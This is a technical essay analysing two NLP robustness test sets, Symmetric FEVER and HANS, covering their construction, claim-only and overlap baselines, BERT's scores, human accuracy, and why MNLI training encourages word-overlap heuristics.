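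The published scores almost certainly cover only the 717 new pairs and leave out the originals. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, list BERT's 58.3% with a test size of 717, which is 3 × 239. The code repository for the original paper, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), also supports this. In it, the new pairs have identifiers ending in 2, 3 or 4, and a rerun of BERT appears under the heading "Symmetric (generated)". In the copy of the instructions at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the name of the data file for the 2019 paper also ends in "generated".

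### Why 58% is not eight points above chance

Schuster and colleagues say that deciding from the claim alone is equivalent to guessing at random on their test set. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) repeat this in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. It is correct for complete sets of four, where any rule that uses only the claim gets exactly one of each claim's two pairs right.

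Without the original pair, this balance is gone. The original claim now appears only once, under the reverse of its FEVER label, so a rule that got the original right must get this pair wrong. The new claim still appears twice, which gives the rule one right answer. Its score on the three generated pairs is then one in three. A rule that got the original wrong scores two in three. If a claim-only rule labels a share a of the originals correctly, its accuracy on the generated pairs is

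a · 1/3 + (1 − a) · 2/3 = (2 − a)/3.

The better the rule works on the originals, the worse it does on the generated pairs.

| Claim-only rule | Accuracy on originals | All four pairs | Three generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every original | 100% | 50% | 33.3% |
| As accurate as claim-only RoBERTa on FEVER | 79.1% | 50% | 40.3% |
| Always "refuted" | 58.6% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Coin toss, on average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
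| Always "supported" | 41.4% | 50% | 52.9% |

The first row applies to NSMN, because Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that it had labelled correctly. NSMN scored 58.7% on the generated pairs, compared with the 33.3% it would have scored by ignoring the evidence. Its accuracy over all four pairs is (1 + 3 × 0.587)/4 = 69.0%, compared with 50% if it had ignored the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues do not give BERT's accuracy on the originals, but it was probably high, since BERT does better than NSMN on FEVER as a whole. A rough calculation shows how much the baseline matters. If BERT correctly compares the claim with the evidence in a share q of the sets, and in the rest follows a claim-only rule that is right on the originals, its score on the generated pairs is q + (1 − q)/3. A score of 58.3% then gives q ≈ 37%, whereas a baseline of 50% would give only 17%. Real models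 do not separate the two strategies this neatly, but using 50% as the baseline underestimates how often BERT used the evidence.

Even with the corrected baseline, 58% is far below the annotators' 94% and only about five points above the 52.9% that a model would get by always answering "supported". The score alone doesn't show whether a model often uses the evidence and otherwise follows the cues, or mostly guesses.

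The formula also explains how a model can score below 50%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) tests TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT, as a bias model (a deliberately weak model that is likely to pick up cues). TinyBERT scored 69.4% on FEVER and 43.1% on the symmetric test. A claim-only rule with 69.4% accuracy on the originals would score (2 − 0.694)/3 = 43.5%. The two scores are close, but this is not conclusive, because TinyBERT received the evidence as well as the claim, and its accuracy on these originals may have differed from its accuracy on FEVER.

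Schmaltz and Beam's system, which adds layers to BERT that match claims with evidence, scored 60.8% on the 717 pairs, close to ordinary BERT's score. They report 81.6% on the 239 pairs where only the claim is new and 50.4% on the other 478, where the evidence is new.

The second figure, 50.4%, is much higher than a claim-only rule would score on those pairs, although Schmaltz and Beam call it essentially no better than chance. Every new claim appears once with the original evidence and once with the new evidence, under opposite labels. A claim-only rule that scores 81.6% on the first group must therefore score 18.4% on the written pairs. If it did well on the original pairs, it would also get most of the old claims with new evidence wrong. The system's higher score suggests that the new evidence changed many of its answers, though not nearly enough.

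### Two versions of the test set

The repository contains two versions of Symmetric FEVER. Version 0.1, which most authors call version 1, is the one in the 2019 paper and has no separate development and test sets. Version 0.2 adds new cases and has a development set of 708 pairs and a test set of 712, so researchers can tune a model on one and test it on the other.

The second version also contains original FEVER pairs, and Schmaltz and Beam attribute its higher scores to them. Its sizes, 708 and 712, are both multiples of four, which suggests that it consists of complete sets of four. If so, its claim-only baseline is 50%.

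Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tested BERT on both versions. The table shows their results alongside the other scores for ordinary BERT. Any margins are standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Scores for ordinary BERT | FEVER | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, paper | 86.2% | 58.3% | |
| Schuster and colleagues, rerun | 85.9% ± 0.5 | 57.5% ± 1.6 | |
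| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0% | 56.5% | |
| *Learning from others' mistakes* | 85.6% ± 0.3 | 55.1% ± 1.5 | |
| Utama and colleagues | 85.8% ± 0.1 | 57.9% ± 1.1 | 64.4% ± 0.6 |

Neither Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues nor *Learning from others' mistakes* names a version, but both compare their results with Schuster and colleagues' scores on version 1, and their own BERT scores fit that version.

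The originals can account for nearly all of the difference between versions. Suppose that the generated pairs in version 2 are as hard as those in version 1, and that BERT does as well on the originals as on FEVER in general. The figures of Utama and colleagues then predict a version 2 score of

(85.8 + 3 × 57.9)/4 = 64.9%,

against the 64.4% they measured. For the system of Schmaltz and Beam, the same calculation gives 68.8%, and the measured score was 70.8%.

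A reader who overlooks the version could therefore mistake a six-point difference between test sets for progress. Ordinary BERT scores higher on version 2 (64.4%) than Schuster and colleagues' debiased BERT on version 1 (61.6%). *Learning from others' mistakes* also mistakenly lists 57.46% as the result of Schuster and colleagues' debiasing method, but in the repository that is the score of the ordinary BERT baseline.

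### Using the set for training

A recent experiment shows what can go wrong when researchers train on part of this small test set. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) used 316 claims from the set, without evidence, as a negative control. A sound method should find nothing in such a test. They combined BERT's vectors for the words of each claim in different ways and trained simple classifiers on the results. In each round, they trained on four fifths of the claims and tested on the rest.

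Their method for combining the vectors scored 49.4%, as they had hoped. Plain averaging scored 40.5%, and using only the vector at the classification marker scored 37.5%. The low scores come from near-duplicates. Of the 316 claims, 228 have a twin that differs by a small edit and has the opposite label. BERT gives the two claims similar vectors, and the twin of a test claim is in the training data four times out of five. The classifier then gives the test claim its twin's label, which is wrong.

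Konior and colleagues argue that the way this set is built prevents claim-only methods from beating chance. This is guaranteed only if each claim appears under both labels, and their description of the twins suggests that each claim has only one. In that case, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" could always be labelled refuted and "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" always supported, which would make "did not" a cue again. A score near 50% could then result from a cue and the effect of the twins cancelling each other out.

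### Small numbers and strange evidence

For a model with 58% accuracy on 717 independent pairs, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/717), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either way. Pairs in the same set share texts, so they are not independent and this is only a rough guide. The random seed used in training also adds variation. In the table of BERT scores, the results on FEVER lie within 0.6 points of each other, and those on version 1 are spread over 3.2 points. A difference of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

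The evidence is also a problem, because annotators had to invent facts to reverse the label of a true claim. Schmaltz and Beam give examples in which the diplomat Caroline Kennedy becomes Armenian and the film *Colombiana* becomes Pakistani. Other changes alter what kind of thing the evidence describes. *Star Trek: Discovery* becomes a Lady Gaga album, and the television series *Bones* becomes an American cuisine heavy on meat and dairy.

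Such changes may be especially hard for a model that has learned from its pretraining text what *Bones* is. If it still labels "Bones is a television series" as supported, it may be following a cue in the claim or relying on what it remembers, and a low score on the set does not show which. Some of the invented sentences also read oddly. In the evidence about Simón Bolívar, the annotator replaced "known as El Libertador" with "not known by any other name". Schmaltz and Beam point out that a real biography would leave out such a statement.

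Unusual pairs also seem to contribute to the low scores. The system calculates how closely a claim matches its evidence and how closely the pair matches the chosen label. Keeping only answers with closer matches than the average correct answer in training left 343 of the 717 pairs and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 75.8%. On ordinary FEVER pairs, the same filter barely changed accuracy (92.6% before, 92.1% after). Unusual pairs don't fully explain the low scores, though, because accuracy on the remaining pairs with new evidence was still only 66.2%, compared with 89.9% on those where only the claim was new.

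Schuster and colleagues could reply that a fact-verification model should follow the evidence it receives, however surprising. The claim about Halep's Wimbledon title shows why this matters in practice. But winning a new title is an ordinary change, unlike a television series becoming a cuisine. VitaminC, a later dataset, takes much of its contrasting evidence from real Wikipedia edits. A careful reader might also suspect that the series and the cuisine are two different things called "Bones" and conclude that the evidence is not enough, just as the sentences about boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic may describe two events. The two annotators had that option and still agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, so this ambiguity cannot affect many pairs.

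Symmetric FEVER has no third label for insufficient evidence, which is harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues left out pairs with this label because they are "easy to generate". Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are not easy to generate without shortcuts, since models trained with placeholder evidence never recognised insufficient evidence in realistic passages. Symmetric FEVER cannot detect this failure because it doesn't include such pairs.

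The missing label also complicates scoring. The training data in the repository has three labels, so a model trained on it may answer "not enough information", which is never correct on this test. A claim-only model that gives this answer for a claim gets both of that claim's pairs wrong, so its score can fall below 50% even over complete sets of four. This could partly explain TinyBERT's score of 43.1%. Comparing only the probabilities of the two remaining labels avoids the problem.

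Symmetric FEVER leaves out retrieval, so Schuster and colleagues propose it as an addition to the full FEVER evaluation. Bekoulis and colleagues similarly advise developers of fact-checking systems not to test them on FEVER alone.

The symmetry removes cues found in either text alone, but not cues that depend on both. In another set of four pairs, the original claim and evidence both describe Tim Roth as an English actor, and the new claim and evidence both describe him as American. A rule that checks only whether the nationality in the claim also occurs in the evidence gets all four pairs right, without any grasp of who did what to whom or whether a sentence asserts or denies something. A high score on Symmetric FEVER can therefore come partly from matching words across the two texts.

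## HANS: hypotheses made only of words from the premise

Matching words between the premise and the hypothesis does not help on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs.

### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues expected models trained on SNLI or MNLI to pick up one or more of three heuristics. Each outputs "entailment" under its own condition:

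- The lexical overlap heuristic applies when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, in any order.
- The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- The constituent heuristic applies when the hypothesis is a complete unit of the premise's parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases and phrases into clauses.

A complete unit is always an unbroken stretch, and an unbroken stretch always consists of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. Take the invented premise "The senator said that the judge near the actor danced" and three hypotheses:

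| Hypothesis | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge near the actor danced. | applies | applies | applies |
| The actor danced. | applies | applies | does not apply |
| The actor said that the senator danced. | applies | does not apply | does not apply |

"The actor danced" is not a grammatical unit of this premise, because "the actor" is part of the phrase "near the actor", which describes the judge. The senator may be wrong about the judge, so the premise entails none of the three hypotheses, and each heuristic gives a wrong answer wherever it applies.

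On other pairs the same heuristics give the right answer. HANS has both kinds:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailed |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | not entailed |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | entailed |
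| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | not entailed |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | entailed |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | not entailed |

(A strict reader could object that people sometimes use "before" of things that never happened.)

McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of examples apart. The hypotheses in the lexical overlap group are never unbroken stretches of the premise, and those in the subsequence group are not meant to be constituents. This makes it possible to predict how a model that follows one of the heuristics will score on the non-entailed pairs of each group:

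| Heuristic the model follows | Lexical overlap group | Subsequence group | Constituent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence | no prediction | 0% | 0% |
| Constituent | no prediction | no prediction | 0% |

One type of subsequence example does not quite fit. In "The senators paid in the office danced", the words "the senators paid in the office" do form a complete unit, a noun phrase meaning the senators whom somebody paid there. But as a hypothesis, the same words form a sentence in which the senators do the paying.

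### From template to test pair

McCoy and colleagues did not ask anyone to write the pairs. They wrote templates and let a program fill in the words. One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. If the program picks "banker", "behind", "athlete" and "waited", the premise is "The banker behind the athlete waited" and the hypothesis is "The athlete waited". The template fixes the label, which here is "non-entailment" whatever words the program picks.

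Each heuristic has five templates that support it and five that contradict it. HANS has 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 pairs in total, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. Many templates have several versions, so McCoy and colleagues also call the 30 types "subcases". For instance, a relative clause can describe either the subject or the object of the premise.

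HANS has a small vocabulary, and most of its sentences describe people using the same 16 nouns, such as "judge", "tourist" and "athlete", in the singular or plural. Combined with 16 verbs that take an object, these nouns give about 16,000 possible sentences of the form "The judge thanked the tourists". HANS uses 1,000 of them as premises for its simplest subcase, in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object.

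HANS sentences describe people so that a hypothesis still makes sense when its subject and object are swapped. A judge can thank a tourist and a tourist can thank a judge, so a model needs the premise to tell who thanked whom. If the program could turn "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without looking at the premise. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from an earlier dataset in which any noun makes sense with any verb, and checked by hand the words they added.

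A second control concerns the grammar of particular verbs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognising this requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed". If the verb appeared in a model's training data only in phrases like "believed the man", the model would have had no chance to learn this. McCoy and colleagues therefore used a verb in such a template only if it occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the template relies on.

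HANS has two labels instead of three because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed pair was neutral or a contradiction. Given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is neutral because the actor may have helped too. But someone who mentions only the judge's help seems to imply that the actor gave none, so a crowd worker might reasonably choose contradiction. McCoy and colleagues therefore merged both labels into "non-entailment".

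Models trained on MNLI output three labels, which must be converted to the two used in HANS. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment". Another method is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing them with entailment. If a model gave entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the first method would yield "entailment" and the second "non-entailment". The choice made little difference because the models nearly always gave one label a probability above 50%.

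### Scores by label

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. They chose three because each processes sentences in a way that might lead it to adopt one of the heuristics. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words across the two texts without any information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN builds up a sentence's meaning along a parse tree supplied with the input. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT.

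| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models output "entailment" for almost every example. The scores for DA and ESIM are very close to what the lexical overlap heuristic predicts. The result was similar when McCoy and colleagues merged the labels in the training data instead of after training. BERT then scored 98%, 100% and 99% on the entailed groups and 4%, 2% and 20% on the non-entailed groups.

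An overall score would hide most of this. Each of the six groups has 5,000 pairs, so BERT's mean accuracy is

(95 + 99 + 98 + 16 + 4 + 16)/6 = 54.7%.

Always answering "entailment" gives 50% accuracy. So does picking one of the three MNLI labels at random, since this gets a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the others right. BERT got 97% of the entailed pairs and 12% of the others right, which rules out the explanation that odd sentences confused it and it mostly guessed. Its overall accuracy of 55% is too close to 50% to rule this out alone.

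A rule that doesn't use the premise can score higher than BERT. In one of the entailed subcases the hypothesis doesn't begin with "The" ("Tourists helped the lawyer"), and in another it leaves out the verb's usual object ("The author read"). No other subcase produces hypotheses of either form. A rule that outputs "entailment" for these two forms and "non-entailment" for everything else correctly labels 2,000 of the entailed pairs and all 15,000 non-entailed pairs.

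| | Entailed | Not entailed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 97% | 12% | 54.7% |
| Rule based on the form of the hypothesis | 13% | 100% | 56.7% |

The overall score does measure something. Let e be the share of entailed pairs for which a model outputs "entailment", and f the share of non-entailed pairs for which it does so. Then

overall accuracy = (e + (1 − f))/2 = 1/2 + (e − f)/2.

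For BERT, e is 97.3% and f is 88%, so the score of 54.7% reflects a difference of about nine points in how often it outputs "entailment". Because the overall score depends only on this difference, it doesn't show which answer the model leans towards, which HANS was built to measure.

Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs alone can mislead as well, because a model can raise it by outputting "entailment" less often on all pairs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared many fine-tuned models and found that, for all three heuristics, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs tended to do worse on the entailed ones. In the constituent group, models that avoided the heuristic also tended to do worse on ordinary test data. The paper conjectures that these models had failed to learn syntax, not that they had learned to generalise better.

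McCoy and colleagues point out that SPINN did best on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, with 6% correct, and suggest that its parse trees helped, since the hypotheses in that group do not correspond to units of the tree. But SPINN also did worst on the entailed pairs in that group, with 96% correct. It predicted entailment for 96% of the entailed pairs and 94% of the non-entailed ones, and this two-point difference is the same as for DA and ESIM, so on this measure it was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The evidence that parse trees helped is stronger in the constituent group, where the difference is four points for SPINN and zero for the other two, though four points is still small for a model that had the correct structure as part of its input.

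### Results by type of sentence

BERT's few correct answers on the non-entailed pairs are concentrated in certain subcases. The examples in this table are invented but follow the HANS templates.

| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The banker thanked the athlete. | The athlete thanked the banker. | 0% |
| Overlap | The student near the judge advised the actors. | The actors advised the judge. | 25% |
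| Overlap | The senators called the doctor who the artist admired. | The doctor called the artist. | 18% |
| Overlap | The lawyers saw the author and the banker. | The author saw the banker. | 39% |
| Overlap | The tourist was stopped by the manager. | The tourist stopped the manager. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The judge heard the tourist resigned. | The judge heard the tourist. | 2% |
| Subsequence | The banker behind the authors ran. | The authors ran. | 6% |
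| Subsequence | The artist who avoided the lawyer arrived. | The lawyer arrived. | 1% |
| Subsequence | The athletes helped in the library slept. | The athletes helped in the library. | 0% |
| Subsequence | While the actor moved the senators waited. | The actor moved the senators. | 10% |
| Constituent | If the students danced, the manager resigned. | The students danced. | 50% |
| Constituent | If the students danced, the manager resigned. | The manager resigned. | 0% |
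| Constituent | The doctor claimed that the athletes ran. | The athletes ran. | 22% |
| Constituent | The judge slept, or the tourists shouted. | The judge slept. | 1% |
| Constituent | Supposedly the actor arrived. | The actor arrived. | 8% |

BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps, which is remarkable because these are among the simplest sentences in HANS. The score also rules out the length rule from the twelve invented pairs ("entailed" when the hypothesis is shorter). That rule would get every swap right, because both sentences in a swap have the same number of words.

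But these figures come from a single trained model, and some vary widely by chance from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, while accuracy on the passive sentences never exceeded 4%.

BERT's best result in the overlap group is 39%, on premises where "and" joins two nouns. Part of this comes from BERT outputting "entailment" less often for such sentences in general. It did so for only 77% of the entailed pairs of this kind ("The lawyers saw the author and the banker", so "The lawyers saw the banker"), its lowest score on any entailed subcase, and for 61% of the non-entailed ones.

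The constituent group allows closer comparisons because its subcases come in matching sets. The sentences in each set have nearly the same structure, and the label depends on the meaning of one word or short phrase. The table gives the share of pairs for which BERT output "entailment".

| Entailed with | Share | Not entailed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because", "although" (clause after the word) | 100% | "if", "unless" (clause after the word) | 50% |
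| "remembered that", "knew that" | 99% | "said that", "claimed that" | 78% |
| "certainly", "clearly" | 100% | "probably", "supposedly" | 92% |
| "and" | 100% | "or" | 99% |
| "because", "although" (the other clause) | 100% | "if", "unless" (the other clause) | 100% |

BERT responded somewhat to "if" and "unless", which a model strictly following any of the three heuristics could not do. But it did so only for the clause directly after the word. Given "If the students danced, the manager resigned", it always predicted that the manager resigned. It also treated "or" almost exactly like "and".

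A model can be somewhat sensitive to "if" without using sentence structure. DA, which has no access to word order, got 14% of the pairs with a clause under "if" or "unless" right, presumably because the word itself made the model less likely to predict entailment. SPINN got 29% of these pairs right. It also got 20% of the pairs with "or" right, compared with 1% for BERT.

BERT did better on the non-entailed constituent pairs (16%) than on the subsequence pairs (4%), which is unexpected because a model that follows the subsequence heuristic should fail on both. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sentences they chose for the subsequence group may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic with exceptions for some special cases. There is independent evidence for the first explanation, and the results for "if" fit the second.

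That evidence comes from research on how people read. Three of the five non-entailed subsequence subcases are garden-path sentences, which lead readers to expect one structure but have another. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains that readers of "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" first take "fed" as the main verb, and only "remained" shows that somebody fed the lamb to the girl. The HANS sentence about athletes helped in the library has the same structure. In "While the actor moved the senators waited", readers at first think the actor moved the senators. A comma after "moved" would prevent the mistake, but the HANS template leaves it out.

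*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) reports that people slow down most on sentences of the first type, less on the type with the missing comma, and least on sentences like "The judge heard the tourist resigned". BERT's scores of 0%, 10% and 2% do not follow that order, but they are all so low that the order means little. People also sometimes end up with the wrong meaning. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin.

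Garden paths do not explain the low scores on the other subsequence cases. "The banker behind the authors ran" would not mislead a human reader, but BERT got 6% of pairs with this kind of premise right. SPINN got none of them right, although its input showed that "the banker behind the authors" was the subject.

### How well people do

McCoy and colleagues also gave HANS pairs to people. They divided the set into 114 finer categories by template version and by the word that determines the label, such as "believed" or "assumed". They took 20 pairs from each category and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for five judgements per pair. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten control pairs. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis was the premise with "did not" added.

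The results include only the 95 workers who got all ten controls right, and exclude 105 others. These 95 workers judged 76% of the HANS pairs correctly. Three linguists who had not heard of the project each judged one pair from every category, and were right on 97%.

The requirement to get all ten controls right was strict, and it excluded more than half of the workers. If every worker had a 93% chance of getting each control right, only about 48% would pass (0.93¹⁰). Some of the excluded workers may therefore have made only one mistake. But the excluded workers spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each pair, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who stayed in, which suggests that many were not reading carefully. Without the exclusions, the crowd's accuracy would probably have been lower than 76%.

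Even the careful workers found HANS difficult. They were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed ones, whereas McCoy and colleagues cite 92% for workers from the same population on MNLI. The difficulty may lie in the sentences or in disputable labels, and which it is affects how to interpret a model's score. In either case, the workers' errors look very different from BERT's. If the workers had relied on word overlap, as the models seem to have done, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs than on the non-entailed ones.

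The comparison is inexact because people and models judged different mixtures of pairs. Each of the 114 categories contributed equally to the human sample, so a subcase with many possible words counts for more there than it does in HANS as a whole. This weighting could shift the averages by some points but could hardly turn 97% and 12% into 75% and 77%.

### What each test set balances

Symmetric FEVER and HANS both stop a cue from predicting the label by making it equally common under both labels. Schuster and colleagues balanced the words of each text taken alone, while McCoy and colleagues balanced a relation between the two texts, in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

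The SNLI figures given earlier (8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the rest) show how strong this second cue can be. If the three labels are equally common, the probability of entailment given full overlap is

8.8/(8.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 96%.

In HANS it is 50%.

| | Symmetric FEVER | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common under both labels | every claim and every evidence text | full overlap between the two texts |
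| Can still predict the label | matches between particular words in the two texts | particular words in one text |
| Score of a model that follows the targeted heuristic | 50% over complete sets of four | 100% on entailed pairs, 0% on the others |
| Source of the pairs | 956 pairs, based on FEVER and extended by hand | 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates |

In HANS, some single words predict the label. Every premise that begins with "unless" belongs to a non-entailed pair, and every premise that begins with "certainly" belongs to an entailed one. In the constituent group, a model that had learned a short list of such words could get nearly every pair right from the premise alone. These words affect whether the hypothesis follows, whereas "did not" in FEVER is an accidental cue. "Unless", for example, removes the commitment to what comes after it. The unusual hypotheses that begin without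 "The", however, are an accident of the templates. Neither kind of cue matters much for a model trained only on MNLI, which has had no chance to learn the patterns in the HANS templates, but both matter once developers add HANS-like examples to the training data.

Symmetric FEVER has the opposite weakness, as the pairs about Tim Roth's nationality show. How much a model could gain from word matching on such data is uncertain. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) measured how many two-word sequences claims share with their evidence in FEVER and in VitaminC, and found only slightly more overlap in supported pairs than in refuted ones. Counting shared phrases would therefore not help a model much on FEVER, but checking a particular word, such as the nationality, might.

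A score of 50% on complete sets of four in Symmetric FEVER could also come from guessing, but a score near 0% on the 15,000 non-entailed pairs in HANS could not. A score that low requires a consistent preference for the wrong answer. HANS alone does not show that overlap causes this preference, because it has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that output "entailment" for every short, simple sentence would get the same scores.

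HANS is also less varied than its number of pairs suggests. All 1,000 pairs in a subcase share one structure or a few variants of it, and BERT's accuracy was at or near 0% or 100% in most of the 30 subcases. More pairs from the same templates would therefore add almost no information. The choice of 15 non-entailed constructions limits HANS, as the small number of claims limits Symmetric FEVER.

Nothing prevents a test set from balancing both kinds of cue. The passive sentences in HANS come close. Take two premises and two hypotheses made from the same words:

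| | The manager stopped the tourist. | The tourist stopped the manager. |
|---|---|---|
| The tourist was stopped by the manager. | entailed | not entailed |
| The manager was stopped by the tourist. | not entailed | entailed |

Each text appears once under each label, as in Symmetric FEVER, and word overlap is complete in all four pairs, as in HANS. HANS has pairs of these kinds in its two passive subcases, although it does not group them into sets. DA, ESIM and BERT all scored 100% on the entailed passives and 0% on the non-entailed ones. DA could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because they contain the same words and it has no access to word order. BERT does have access to word order, but it gave the same answers on these sentences.

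## Why training settles on the heuristic

BERT can distinguish between word orders, but it answered the passive sentences in HANS as if it could not. McCoy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. They counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it.

### What the exceptions are worth

The heuristic is right on 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs to which it applies, or 89%. The 261 exceptions are 0.066% of the 392,702 training pairs, so getting all of them right would raise a model's training accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

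The effect on the loss is just as small. Take a model that treats all full-overlap pairs alike and gives entailment the probability that fits them best, 89.2%. With neutral and contradiction counted as one label, its average loss on these pairs is

−0.892 · ln 0.892 − 0.108 · ln 0.108 ≈ 0.342.

A model that got every one of these pairs right with full confidence would have a loss of zero on them. Averaged over the whole training set, the improvement is

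0.342 × 2,419/392,702 ≈ 0.0021.

A model that guesses, giving each of the three labels a probability of one third, has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. Replacing the heuristic with a perfect rule would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.2% of that amount.

The average loss does not show how high the loss is on individual exceptions. A model that gives entailment a probability of 99% on an exception has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 on that pair, four times the loss of guessing. The exceptions are few, but each has a large effect on the weights for as long as the model confidently gets it wrong.

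The same count covers the two narrower heuristics. Because each is a special case of the one before, subtraction gives the figures for three separate groups, which match the three groups in HANS:

| Full-overlap pairs in MNLI | Entailed | Not entailed | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is a constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |
| Other unbroken stretches | 270 | 14 | 95.1% |
| Other full overlap | 884 | 189 | 82.4% |
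| All | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |

The training set has only 14 pairs like the non-entailed ones in the HANS subsequence group, where BERT did worst.

A model can also handle about half of the exceptions without giving up the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A second heuristic that predicts contradiction for such pairs gets these right. If it causes no errors on other pairs, 128 exceptions remain, or about one training pair in 3,000, and the overlap heuristic is right on 94% of the remaining pairs it applies to. The second heuristic does not help with a subject-object swap, which contains no negation.

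MNLI has this shortage even though it covers several genres, so McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have it too. Their conjecture is plausible, because someone asked to contradict "The doctor visited the lawyer" is more likely to write that the doctor stayed at home than to swap the two nouns.

### Having information and using it

The counts explain why a model can keep the heuristic but not why the model adopts it, since a rule based on meaning fits both the exceptions and the other pairs. A model may adopt the heuristic because its architecture cannot represent the difference between the two rules. DA, for example, has no access to word order, so no training set could teach it to recognise a subject-object swap.

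For the other models, McCoy and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the data. They first argue that MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics, because SPINN, trained on the same pairs, did better than DA and ESIM on non-entailed pairs in the subsequence and constituent groups. This is weak support. The advantage was small, and SPINN did worse than the other two on entailed constituent pairs, so part of the advantage may come from predicting "entailment" less often.

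McCoy and colleagues cite 2019 experiments in which the pretrained BERT model they used did well at subject-verb agreement. To choose between "sleeps" and "sleep" in "The doctor who met the lawyers sleeps", a model has to pick out the subject from the other nouns. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased the information, because MNLI is much smaller than the pretraining text. They believe BERT could still tell subjects from objects, but that MNLI had not made clear that the difference matters for entailment.

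They mention a similar contrast in recurrent networks. InferSent, trained on SNLI, showed little sign of building sentence meanings from their parts, but networks of the same type clearly did so when their training task depended on it.

If fine-tuning did damage what BERT knew about grammar, freezing the pretrained weights should help. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) tested this with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into each layer of a network while its other weights stay fixed. Models with adapters did worse on HANS than fully fine-tuned ones. The larger BERT scored 57% with adapters and 72% with full fine-tuning, and the larger RoBERTa scored 76% and 80%. Each adapter result comes from a single run, and adapters have far fewer weights to train, which may limit them in other ways. Still, the results give no sign that damage to pretrained knowledge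 is the problem.

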